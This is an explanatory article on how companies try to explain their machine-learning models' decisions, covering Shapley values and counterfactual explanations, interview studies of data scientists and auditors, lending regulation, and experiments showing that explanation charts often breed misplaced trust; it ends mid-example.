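# How companies try to explain the decisions of their own AI models

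## Black-box models, explanations and who inside a company is asked for them

Machine-learning models are programs that derive a rule from past cases and apply it to new ones. For example, a bank can train one on its old loan records to predict which applicants will fail to repay. The resulting rule may combine hundreds of inputs in ways that nobody at the bank wrote down, which makes its predictions hard to explain. Insurers, social networks and the makers of chatbots have the same difficulty with their models. When somebody demands a reason for a model's decision, the job of finding one tends to fall to data scientists, the employees who build, test and maintain models.

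When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant may call customer service to ask why. The agent can see that the application failed, perhaps with a score, and passes the question to the lending department. A loan officer there knows that the bank rejects anyone whose predicted risk of default is 20% or more, and that this applicant's figure was 30%. But the applicant wants to know why the figure was 30%, so the loan officer has to ask the data scientist who maintains the model. She has the code and the training data, and she can rerun the model. She may still have no ready answer, because the code contains instructions for combining numbers and doesn't state reasons for the result.

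Companies are asked to explain their models' decisions. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed staff at one company that had to give customers reasons for its underwriting decisions and at another that needed explanations to answer complaints.

### Too complex to follow, or kept secret

A model is a black box when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) writes that this can be because the model is too complicated for any human to understand, as deep neural networks tend to be, or because a company owns it and keeps it secret.

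A model can be secret without needing to be complicated. COMPAS is a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that three if-then rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predict re-arrest as well as COMPAS does. Conversely, a company could publish every number in a neural network and its customers would still not understand how the network makes decisions. Bhatt and colleagues make a similar point about releasing code, which most users could not use to work out what happened to them.

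When a company keeps a model secret, customers, courts and rival firms cannot see how it works, but the company's own staff can still read the formula. If the model is too complex, the staff cannot understand it either. A bank that buys its credit scores from another firm may face both problems, since its data scientists see only the scores. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists several reasons companies keep models secret. They want to protect trade secrets, they owe privacy to the other people in their data, and they fear that applicants who know the rule will game it. A company that declines to explain a decision may therefore be either unable or unwilling to do so, and disclosure would help only if it is unwilling.

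### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

The refused applicant is asking for a local explanation, an account of why the model gave one output. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all applicants.

Feature attribution is one way to produce a local explanation. It gives each of the model's inputs, called features, a share of the credit or blame for the output. The best-known version uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In feature attribution, the inputs replace the players and the prediction replaces the winnings. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on earlier uses of this idea to create SHAP, now the common software for estimating Shapley values.

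Suppose the bank's model has only two inputs, income and missed payments. The data scientist works out the predicted risk for each combination of inputs that she might reveal to the model:

| Inputs the model has | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Income only | 14% |
| Missed payments only | 22% |
| Both | 30% |

The applicant's risk is 30%, which is 20 points above the starting figure of 10%. Shapley values divide those 20 points between income and missed payments. If income comes first, it raises the risk from 10% to 14%, or 4 points. If it comes after missed payments, it raises the risk from 22% to 30%, or 8 points. There is no reason to prefer either order, so income's Shapley value is the average, 6 points. Missed payments add 12 points when they come first (10% to 22%) and 16 when they come after income (14% to 30%). Their average is 14, which together with income's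 6 makes up the full 20.

For a model with n inputs, the general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here φᵢ is input i's share. S is any set of the other inputs, including the empty set, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the prediction when the model has only those inputs. The sum runs over every S. The last bracket is the change in the prediction when input i is added to S. The fraction before it is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1.

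The calculation for income uses two sets. When S is empty, the weight is 0! × 1! ÷ 2!, or one half, and the change is 4 points. When S contains missed payments, the weight is 1! × 0! ÷ 2!, again one half, and the change is 8 points. Half of 4 plus half of 8 gives 6, as before.

Income alone adds 4 points and missed payments alone add 12, which makes 16. The other 4 of the 20 points appear only when the model has both inputs, perhaps because a missed payment is a worse sign in someone with little money to fall back on. The Shapley calculation gives 2 of these points to each input, so a reader who sees only "6 and 14" cannot tell that the combination mattered.

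Most models will not run with an input missing, so SHAP calculates the "income only" prediction by averaging. The 10% in the table is the average prediction when the data scientist fixes nothing about the applicant, and the 14% is the average when she fixes the income and lets the payment record vary. Strictly, she should average over the payment records of people with a similar income. A common shortcut is to treat the inputs as independent and draw the records from everybody, which is easier to compute but less accurate if poorer customers miss more payments. Such choices are one reason two attribution methods can disagree about the same prediction.

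Lundberg and Lee justify Shapley values with a proof. They show that, of all the methods that give each input a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The contributions, plus the starting figure, must equal the model's prediction. A missing input must get zero. And if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share must not fall. Calculating exact Shapley values can take a lot of computation, because the number of sets of inputs doubles with each extra input. Two inputs give four sets, as in the table, and twenty give more than a million. SHAP therefore estimates the values for most real models.

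Bhatt and colleagues describe one firm serving lenders that presented the results as each factor's percentage share of the decision, with a sign for the direction of its effect. In that format, the applicant would learn that missed payments accounted for 70% of the rise in predicted risk and income for 30%. This partly explains the decision, but it doesn't show how many fewer missed payments would have been enough for approval.

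### What would have changed the answer

A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output. Wachter and colleagues, who introduced the idea to machine learning, give the example of a lender that refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them with an income of £45,000.

Suppose the applicant at the bank missed three payments last year. The data scientist changes that number to one, leaves the income unchanged and runs the model again. The predicted risk is now 18%, below the bank's limit of 20%. Customer service can then tell the applicant that the bank would have granted the loan with one missed payment instead of three.

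She could not have got this from the Shapley values. The 14 points for missed payments measure the effect of revealing this applicant's payment record to the model, compared with leaving it unknown. Subtracting them from 30% therefore does not show that an applicant with a clean record would have had a risk of 16%. To find that risk, she had to run the model again with a clean record.

When a model has many inputs, the data scientist needs a systematic way to search for counterfactuals. Bhatt and colleagues frame this as finding the altered application c that minimises the distance d(x, c), on condition that f(c) differs from f(x), where x is the real application and f is the model's decision. Somebody has to choose how to measure distance, because the mathematics doesn't determine whether two fewer missed payments are a larger or smaller change than £6,000 more in income. Wachter and colleagues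 leave the measure open and suggest giving people several counterfactuals, chosen partly for what they are able to change. Applicants can't undo missed payments, for example, but their income might rise. A careless search can also return an applicant who could not exist, and Bhatt and colleagues found that companies struggled to rule such cases out.

Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help the person affected by a model-assisted decision understand it, contest it, and get a different result in future. The explanation in the loan example can do all three. If the applicant missed only one payment, it exposes an error in the bank's records. If the applicant did miss three, it suggests what to work on, at least until the bank replaces the model.

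The method also suits companies because it describes how the outcome depends on facts about the applicant without disclosing how the model works internally. This is better than no explanation, but it can leave out other reasons for the decision. A company may truthfully tell an applicant that missed payments counted against them, even if the model also marked them down for their postcode. An applicant who suspects discrimination would want to know that.

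### Faithful explanations and interpretable models

Suppose the model did rely mainly on the postcode, in a district where many people miss payments, but the bank's letter gave the applicant's payment record as the reason. The applicant would probably find the letter convincing. They might then spend a year paying every bill on time and get the same refusal. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, would call this explanation plausible, because it convinces people, but not faithful, because it does not reflect how the model reached its output. They suggest that where an explanation has legal consequences, one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

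Rudin thinks any simpler, after-the-fact explanation of a black-box model must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one person in ten. Agreement is also weak evidence of how the model works, because two models can give nearly the same outputs in different ways. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple statistical model of COMPAS's scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data.

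The same caution applies to the Shapley example. The contributions of 6 and 14 add up to the right total, but so would 10 and 10. The sum checks the arithmetic, not whether the explanation is faithful to the model. There is also no agreed test of faithfulness. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats the problem as still open, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and have to rely on indirect measures, whose results can vary from one task or model to another.

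Rudin's remedy is to stop using black-box models for serious decisions and build interpretable models, which are simple enough that the formula itself serves as the explanation. A designer might allow only a handful of inputs, since people can keep about seven things in mind at once, or require that predicted risk can only rise as missed payments rise. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020), a survey that drew on advice from staff at the bank NatWest, puts linear regression and small decision trees in this class, and neural networks and large collections of trees outside it. But a model's type does not guarantee that it is interpretable, since a decision tree with thousands of branches is as hard to follow as many neural networks.

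Whether companies would lose accuracy by switching to interpretable models is in dispute. Lundberg and Lee start from the view that complex models often predict best on large modern datasets. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tabular data with meaningful columns. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms her team compared on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. The team gained more by seeing what a model was doing and correcting the data. One project cannot prove a general rule, but loan applications are the kind of data she has in mind, so her argument is especially relevant to banks. It applies less to images, where she accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in performance, and her grid data offer little guidance on chatbots.

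She also sees a commercial obstacle. A firm that charges for each prediction has little to sell once customers can work out the prediction themselves.

### The people who want explanations

The applicant is only one of several people with an interest in why the model produced 30%. Bhatt and colleagues, and likewise Belle and Papantonis, list the groups that ask companies to explain their models. Applied to the refused loan, their concerns look roughly like this:

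| Who asks | What they want to know | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Why did the bank refuse me, and what can I change? | A counterfactual explanation in plain words |
| Data scientist | Did the model use these inputs sensibly, or is there a fault in it or in the data? | Feature attributions for this case and similar ones |
| Internal risk and legal teams | Is the model stable, and can the bank defend the reasons it gives? | Tests with slightly altered inputs, and evidence that the reasons are faithful |
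| Executive | Does the model fit the bank's strategy and its published principles on AI? | A short global explanation |
| Regulator | Is the model reliable, and what does it do to customers as a whole? | A global explanation, with results for different groups of customers |

Internal risk and legal teams matter more than their position in the table suggests. In the financial firms that Bhatt and colleagues covered, a model had to pass an internal audit before it was deployed, meaning put into real use where its outputs affect customers. Auditors wanted to know whether the model's design was sound and whether its past predictions had come true. They also wanted to change an input slightly and see how the output changed. If £100 of extra income moved a loan applicant's predicted risk from 30% to 12%, they would have reason to distrust the model, even if its explanation for that loan was convincing.

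Executives have a less specific interest in explanations. A researcher told Bhatt and colleagues that senior managers had strongly promoted explainability, and that in some organisations it had become a formality. Data scientists often want explanations to help them fix their models, and they were the most frequent users in these interviews. One wondered whether a model with 60 inputs might work as well with five.

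An explanation that satisfies one of these people can be useless to another. A chart of 60 attributions may show a data scientist that a column of data is corrupt, but it would baffle the applicant. The applicant needs the sentence about one missed payment instead of three, yet a regulator could read many such sentences without learning whether the bank treats two groups of customers differently. More detail can also carry risks. Three organisations told Bhatt and colleagues they worried that explanations can leak private information, since a determined recipient may be able to use them to reconstruct parts of the model or its training data.

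These questions become obligations under accountability pressure, which is a demand from law, regulators, courts, customers or the press that a company give reasons for what its model did. In the United States, Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes with an official commentary, requires lenders to explain refusals. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains that the notice must either state specific reasons or tell applicants that they can have them within 30 days if they ask within 60. Failing to reach a qualifying score does not count as a reason. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) addressed lenders whose algorithms are too complex to yield reasons. The bureau withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the regulation remains. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will make banks disclose their use of AI,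 show customers all the data behind an AI refusal and let them correct mistakes, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). In the European Union, people can turn to data-protection law and, if a company resists, to the courts. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending, and that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. In NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the campaign group Better Markets complained in November 2026 that the framework is too weak and ignores the fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons.

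## What fieldwork and interviews found inside data science teams

Confidentiality keeps most outsiders from watching corporate data scientists at work. Passi and Jackson (2018), in *Trust in Data Science*, got around this because one of them took a job as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce and media group, which they call DeepNetwork. He worked there from June to November 2017, and the company agreed to let him study his colleagues. His team had eight to eleven members, including him, and built models for businesses the group owned. The two researchers collected more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes.

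In one study of a data science team, staff disagreed about what a model's performance figures meant, whether its results should match their intuition, how far to trust the data, and what to do about a model that nobody could inspect.

### Two projects at DeepNetwork

In one project, the team tried to predict which customers of a subsidiary would cancel a paid service. About 30% of the customers flagged by the better of two models went on to cancel. A business analyst at the subsidiary had hoped for 80% or 90%, and both the analyst and the director of data science were disappointed. Over time, the data scientists came to see a few correct predictions as better than none. They blamed the low figure on the difficulty of the task, since customers leave for reasons that no dataset records, such as an order from the boss. They stopped sorting customers into likely and unlikely to cancel and instead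 gave the subsidiary a list ranked by risk, which drew less attention to the wrong predictions.

The analysts also received a simple global explanation, a list of the inputs with the most weight in the model. Within minutes they called the results useful, because the top inputs were things the business already watched. Nobody in the meeting looked at individual accounts. When one analyst asked why an input he expected was missing from the top ten, the project manager said that the business might already be acting on it, which would make it matter less. He may have been right, but he could have said the same about a model that had learned something wrong. The list can't expose a fault if people treat expected results as support for the model and unexpected ones as discoveries. Passi and Jackson warn that results that feel intuitive can hide biases.

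The argument over a model that nobody could inspect took place at another subsidiary, which sold lenders and car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. The subsidiary hoped to predict which of them would get one. Business staff said that lenders were very likely to approve people with a credit score above 500, so a data scientist whom the researchers call Max built a neural network to predict who was above that line. He had scores for only about 100,000 of roughly a million people, and they came in bands, one of which straddled the line, running from 476 to 525. Every way he tried of handling the people in that band made the model less accurate, so he removed them all from the data. After that, 76% of the people whom the model placed above 500 belonged there.

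The business team disliked the figure and wanted to know what was behind it. "We got no explanation of how things worked," its project manager said. Max had described the algorithm at length, but his formulas soon overwhelmed his audience. He could not say how the network reached its decisions, and he thought that understanding them was "not that important". He compared the model to a child who learns to say "hi" without anyone asking why. The director of data science could tell the business team what type of algorithm it was and how his team had tested it, but not why one customer scored 0.9 and another 0.84. He proposed that they trust the model for now and run a pilot to see whether it worked. The business team refused even the pilot, and Max went back to work on the model.

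Max was explaining how neural networks learn, while the business team mostly wanted to know why this one made a particular decision. Neither kind of explanation would have revealed much about the deleted people, and feature attribution doesn't show whom a data scientist left out of the training data either. But a model trained without the people nearest the dividing line may well do worst on them. The company documented its code carefully but kept a much poorer record of choices like this one, so a later investigator might never learn of the deletion.

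The demand for reasons came from colleagues who, unlike the people who wanted car loans, could stop the project.

### Explaining a model is continuing work

At another company, a large global technology and services firm, software developers also found that explaining a system once was not enough. They came to understand it and helped others do so through repeated, laborious encounters with the system and each other. On this view, how well people can explain a model depends on the people around it as well as its design.

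For *Who needs to know what, when?* (2021), Dhanorkar, Wolf and colleagues interviewed 30 employees of a large technology and consulting company in August and September 2019 about their work across many projects. All had worked on systems for analysing text and had explained one to somebody else. The explanation people needed depended on where the model sat in the product. One model helped drug companies identify influential people in medicine, and its output was close to what the client used. Another sorted text inside a platform for finding obligations in legal contracts, and its output was further from what the client saw. Staff had to judge how much each client knew about AI and how far to simplify, and they worried about revealing too much. The researchers did not interview clients, so these are the concerns of the people giving the explanations.

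Companies still need people to help explain their models' decisions. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes a case in which data analysts help service technicians understand why a system flagged an outlier and which combination of data was decisive. This help depends on managers allowing enough time for it.

### Who used the explanations

Fieldwork in one or two companies cannot show what most companies do. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from about thirty organisations. Roughly twenty were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not use explanation tools, and the researchers asked them what they would want from such tools. The other thirty or so came from about twenty organisations, half of them companies and half academic or non-profit, and described how their organisations used explanations. They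 reported only local explanations in deployed systems, though some had studied global ones.

The researchers list eight of these uses:

| Field | What the model did | Type of explanation | Who used it | How they judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Predicted loan repayment | Feature attribution | Loan officers | Completeness |
| Insurance | Assessed risk | Feature attribution | Risk analysts | Completeness |
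| Content moderation | Found malicious reviews | Feature attribution | Content moderators | Completeness |
| Finance | Guided cash distribution | Feature attribution | Engineers | Sensitivity |
| Facial recognition | Detected smiles | Feature attribution | Engineers | Faithfulness |
| Content moderation | Judged whether posts were positive or negative | Feature attribution | Quality-assurance engineers | Size of change |
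| Health care | Checked applications for Medicare | Counterfactual explanation | Engineers | Size of change |
| Content moderation | Detected objects in images | Smallest alteration that fools the model | Quality-assurance engineers | Size of change |

Engineers used the explanations in five of the eight cases in the table. In the other three, the users were employees who made or checked decisions with the model's help. None of the users listed were people affected by the decisions.

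The last column shows that the smile detector was the only case in which the organisation compared explanations by how faithful they were to the model. Completeness means that the contributions add up to the prediction, which does not make them faithful, as the loan example showed. Sensitivity is how much an explanation changes when the input barely changes, and size of change is how far an input must move before the output flips.

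That company was building models to read drivers' faces. Its engineers used heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected the output. They found that a model for detecting raised cheeks was relying on the mouth. People tend to raise their cheeks when they smile, and the model had learned the wrong sign. The heatmaps exposed a fault that a good score on test data could have hidden. They were much less useful on a large scale, because the engineers could study the heatmaps for a single video but had no way to combine those for 100 million frames into anything meaningful.

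Interviewees in such studies may care more about explanations than most of their profession. Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, instead asked 17 people, mostly at start-ups and smaller firms, about machine learning in general. Many were content to try inputs and look at the outputs. At one shopping start-up, the team tuned a model to win more clicks, and it began to recommend blurry pictures and "weird" content. The team responded with stricter input-output tests.

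Probing worked there because anyone could see that the pictures were bad, but a wrong medical assessment is harder to spot. An executive at a diagnostics start-up told Hopkins and Booth that explanations were unnecessary because the product only supported a human's decision. The executive described blind spots in the model as low risk because a patient might end up with a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 to $60, though the researchers note that the patient might disagree.

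### Why customers did not see them

The organisations that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed wanted to give explanations to affected people. One firm turned Shapley values into percentage shares for lenders, as the previous section described. It hoped that loan applicants would eventually see these shares too, but they did not at the time.

One obstacle was spurious correlation, in which a model finds a link between two things in its data although one does not cause the other. The cheek detector's was harmless, but Dhanorkar and colleagues recount a dangerous one, in which a model trained on hospital records associated asthma with lower risk in pneumonia patients. The records showed better results for people with asthma because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A faithful explanation of that model would say that asthma lowered the patient's risk, which an engineer would recognise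 as a problem but a patient might believe.

Some organisations therefore had experts vet explanations before any user saw them. This protects users from nonsense, but the experts compared each explanation with their own understanding of the subject, and an explanation that conflicts with that understanding may still describe the model correctly. If a company discards the explanations that surprise its experts without changing the model, customers will see only the plausible explanations and miss the model's faults.

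Computing time was another obstacle. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums. It used a method that estimates how a prediction would change if one past case were given slightly more weight in training, but the calculation was too slow to run for customers. When the team ran it anyway, many of the most influential drivers were outliers who affected everyone's premium and had little in common with the person asking.

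The insurer's idea also shows why organisations worried about privacy. An explanation that cites similar past customers uses their records, so the company has to make sure nobody can identify those customers.

Even when a company gets past these obstacles, its customers may not understand the explanations they receive. A consulting firm in the study by Hopkins and Booth used Shapley values to increase customers' trust. It had to design a new display for each type of data, and then found that people did not know how to interpret the numbers. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) is, according to its subtitle, a large-scale experiment on "how developers struggle to design meaningful end-user explanations". A law can require a company to send customers an explanation, but it doesn't give the company's developers the skill to write a good one.

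### Audits, complaints and refused loans

Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners, 17 of them data scientists or machine-learning engineers, at 20 companies. They divide the people involved with a model into builders, breakers and consumers. Breakers are colleagues, such as doctors, product managers and auditors, who know the business or the law and look for problems in what the builders have made.

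In heavily regulated industries, the work of explaining a model can begin before the model exists. Some data scientists and auditors write a paper together that sets out what each input means, how the team will calculate it and why using it does not risk breaking the law. A data engineer at a major bank said that designing the inputs with compliance staff made it easier to win their trust later.

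A data scientist with long experience at large companies said that winning over internal audit was slow. He gave the auditors plots and other material that they could take to their own superiors. As they grew more comfortable, his team gained more freedom in its choice of models and faced less monitoring. The auditors had good reason to relax their checks only if the plots were faithful to the model and not merely plausible.

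The same man had tried LIME, an attribution method that randomly varies one input, runs the model on each variation and fits a simple formula to the results. He got very different answers from one run to the next. SHAP was more consistent, but he stressed that it too gave only an estimate. Instability like LIME's would matter a great deal to a lender, because an applicant who asked twice could get two different reasons for the same refusal.

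Customers' questions usually reach data scientists through other staff. The company that owed customers reasons for its underwriting decisions told Bhatt and colleagues about the need to "show your work". Hong and colleagues report that bank representatives need a justification to give the customer, but also want to grant more loans, so they look for reasons they can act on. One interviewee said that sales staff are often more curious about a refusal than the customer is. Like the applicant, they want to know what would get the loan approved, although they may care less about whether the customer can afford it.

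Sometimes managers are the ones who demand a reason. A scientist who had built a model to detect failing oil pumps pointed out that stopping a pump costs money. Whoever stopped one would have to explain the decision to a manager, and just citing the model's prediction would be a weak argument.

When a deployed model does something odd, the cause may also lie outside it. Even a perfect explanation of the model would not help if the surrounding software had fed it the wrong numbers. One lead data scientist told Hong and colleagues that the gruelling part was working out whether the model or the software was at fault and finding the right people to fix it. Several interviewees had to search beyond the model, and with large amounts of data it could take days just to see the results. A company that has to answer a customer or regulator quickly may not have that long.

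An explanation provided only as a formality can still affect how much people trust a model. A few people interviewed by Hong and colleagues implied that simply having an explanation reassured coworkers and users, because it looked like due diligence. One of them, a design manager, worried about the social pressure this creates. When everyone around them seems to trust a system, people tend to build on it instead of questioning it.

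### Who takes responsibility

Decker, Gross and colleagues, all from the engineering company Siemens, asked industrial companies similar questions for *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2023). They interviewed 36 people at Siemens, start-ups, technical associations and research institutes. It is unclear how many were data scientists, because the paper gives 19 in its text and 11 in a table.

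Most of the data scientists wanted to understand how their models reached decisions, but they were less keen to take responsibility for them, because they found the models hard to test and the risks hard to judge. Several interviewees thought that explanation tools could help, partly by relieving data scientists of that responsibility. The data scientists said that the tools helped them see whether a model had captured meaningful relationships. But a model that relies on sensible inputs can still fail when conditions change, and they said they often couldn't tell from the tools whether a model was ready for use.

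Decker and colleagues also found that interviewees were confused about what regulators would want. Some expected certifiers to test a model on hidden data and ignore how it worked, while others thought certifiers would insist that developers understand their models in depth. This surprised the researchers because the European Commission had already published a draft of its AI law. A company that expects to be tested only on performance has little reason to invest in explanations until somebody demands one.

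The other common complaints were computing cost and a shortage of people who could interpret the results. *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023) suggests that the shortage is hard to fix by hiring experts. It reports interviews with 18 practitioners who worked with text at one large technology company. Their tasks varied, but they had nearly identical problems with explanation methods, including unclear questions at the start and no standard practice across teams. In a follow-up with seven practitioners, even those who called themselves experts were "perpetual intermediates", who could still benefit from regular teaching as they worked.

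### What still holds

Most of these interviews took place before companies made wide use of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) is a partial update, based on interviews between December 2023 and September 2024 with 15 people who worked on explaining language systems, most of them in industry. For text, methods such as SHAP and LIME change individual words and measure the effect on the output.

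Of the 15 interviewees, 73% reported low satisfaction with the methods they used. They wanted explanations to be faithful and simple, but they struggled to evaluate them and did not agree on what "explanation" meant. With so few people, the percentage is a rough guide at best, and the researchers warn against generalising from it. Still, the complaints closely resemble those that Hong and colleagues heard earlier about models for credit and health care.

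Explanations still seem to serve mainly the people who build and study models. *Position* (2026) reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Of these, 58.8% wanted to understand patterns in data, 58.8% wanted to increase trust, and 52.9% wanted to find faults in models. Only three people (8.8%) mentioned complying with regulations. The sample includes researchers, who often have no regulator to satisfy, so the share inside banks or insurers could be much higher.

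Companies have changed how they organise the work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners, published from 2019 to August 2025. The studies cover fairness, privacy and safety as well as explanation. Practitioners have become more aware of these issues, companies have made the work more professional and routine, and more of them use toolkits and guidelines. But practitioners often lack training and support from their organisations, and the toolkits seldom suit their particular product.

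Nearly all of this evidence is what people told researchers about their work. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work. The samples also lean heavily towards the United States, with participants from there in 130 studies and from Asia in only nine. Researchers can learn from an interview that a data scientist trusts SHAP, but they need a test with a known right answer to find out whether that trust is justified. Deng and colleagues found only two controlled experiments.

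## Testing whether explanation tools help data scientists find faults

To test an explanation tool, researchers need a model with faults known to them but not to the tool's users. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted faults in a dataset, trained models on it and watched data scientists look for the faults. The data scientists noticed only a quarter of them. In a larger survey, two-thirds of participants thought the models were ready for use.

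### SHAP and generalized additive models

Each participant used either SHAP or a generalized additive model (GAM), which is a type of interpretable model. A GAM learns one curve for each input and adds up their heights:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here b is a starting figure and f₁(x₁) is the height of the first input's curve at this person's value. For a yes-or-no question, the model converts the score into a probability. A data scientist at the bank could see from the curve for missed payments how much a third one adds to an applicant's score. That amount is the same whatever the applicant earns, so a GAM of this kind may miss some effects of combinations of inputs. But its curves are the whole model, whereas SHAP's charts only summarise a model.

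Both tools draw the same three kinds of chart. One ranks the inputs by their importance across all predictions, one plots how a single input's contribution changes with its value, and one breaks down a single prediction. Running SHAP on a GAM would have taken too much computation, so the researchers paired SHAP with a model that combines many small decision trees. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 90.4% for the trees and 90.7% for the GAM.

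### What eleven data scientists noticed

Kaur and colleagues first asked six data scientists at a large technology company what commonly went wrong in their work. They then added these problems to a set of 1994 US census records, which the models used to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Eleven data scientists, also from a large technology company, explored the data and answered questions about it, six using the GAM and five using SHAP.

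| Problem | What the researchers did | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values filled in badly | Changed the age of 10% of high earners to 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Included education twice, in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours into four crude bands | 3 of 11 |
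| Old data | Asked whether a model from 1994 would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | Asked how to improve the model after seeing 20 of its mistakes | 8 of 11 |

Data scientists hardly needed the charts to spot the last two problems, since most know that data goes out of date and that 20 cases are too few. The first four problems were faults in the data itself. Eleven people had 44 chances to notice one of these faults and did so 11 times, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

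The change to people's ages made the predictions jump at age 38, and the charts showed the jump. One participant saw it and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on age, found that it agreed with SHAP and concluded, "All's good!" The two agreed because both relied on the same corrupted data.

On average, the participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Several trusted the tools partly because they were public and popular. Two, by contrast, made little use of them. One of these two became sceptical after failing to work out how SHAP calculated its scores, which was arguably better than trusting the scores without understanding them.

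Everyone in the study used a tool, and they might have found even fewer faults without one. The results therefore show that the charts were a poor safeguard, but not that they did harm.

### What 197 data scientists made of the charts

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same data, models and tools. About half saw the real charts. For the other half, the researchers rearranged the input names on two of the three charts, so that the least important inputs appeared most important.

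People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they paid some attention to the content. But they were no more likely to voice suspicions about the data or the model, and they rated the model just as ready for deployment. One of them used the false ranking to describe an educated, married worker with a high income, and said it made "actual sense". Across the whole survey, 18.3% gave the model a low rating for deployment, 14.2% were neutral and 67.5% gave it a high rating.

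When asked what the score on the axis meant, only 5.6% of participants described it accurately for the chart of a single prediction, and 1.9% did for each of the other two charts. Roughly half did not understand the scores at all, and many of these participants mistook the scores for the model's predictions. A bank employee who made that mistake with the refused loan could read the 6 points contributed by income as a 6% risk of default.

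People who used the GAM read their charts more accurately than those who used SHAP and found the work less demanding. This only partly supports Rudin's case for interpretable models, because GAM users were just as ready as SHAP users to deploy a faulty model.

People with more experience, and people who read the charts better, tended to give lower deployment ratings, but the links were weak. For example, a participant with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while one with four years' experience saw no red flags. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) found a similar pattern among non-experts, who used five explanation tools, including SHAP, on biased models. The better they understood a model, the less they trusted it. A company that judges explanation tools by how much they raise trust may therefore pick one that people misunderstand.

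Kaur and colleagues conclude that the tools sometimes help data scientists uncover problems, but that their attractive charts and public availability also lead to misplaced trust. They want designers to test tools on the people who will use them, and to build tools that answer follow-up questions and slow down hasty judgements. In *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, Baghele (2021) repeated the design with data scientists at ING Bank. They too fell back on intuition when the charts were unclear. Before trusting the explanations, some wanted to check them with colleagues elsewhere in the business.

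*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) points out that experts who find an explanation useful, rightly or wrongly, become more confident about releasing the model. Their misplaced trust can therefore affect even customers who never see an explanation chart.

### Two correct explanations of one prediction

A data scientist who reads every chart correctly can still get conflicting explanations. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows that Shapley values depend on how the software fills in missing inputs. Its example is a model with two inputs, A and B, each of which is 0 or 1 equally often. The model outputs the value of A and ignores B, but in the data B always equals A.

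Suppose A and B are both 1 for some applicant. The output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the two inputs. The software can fill in a missing input independently, by drawing it from everybody in the data, or it can infer it from the input it knows:

| Inputs the model has | Output if missing inputs are independent | Output if missing inputs are inferred |
|---|---|---|
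| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

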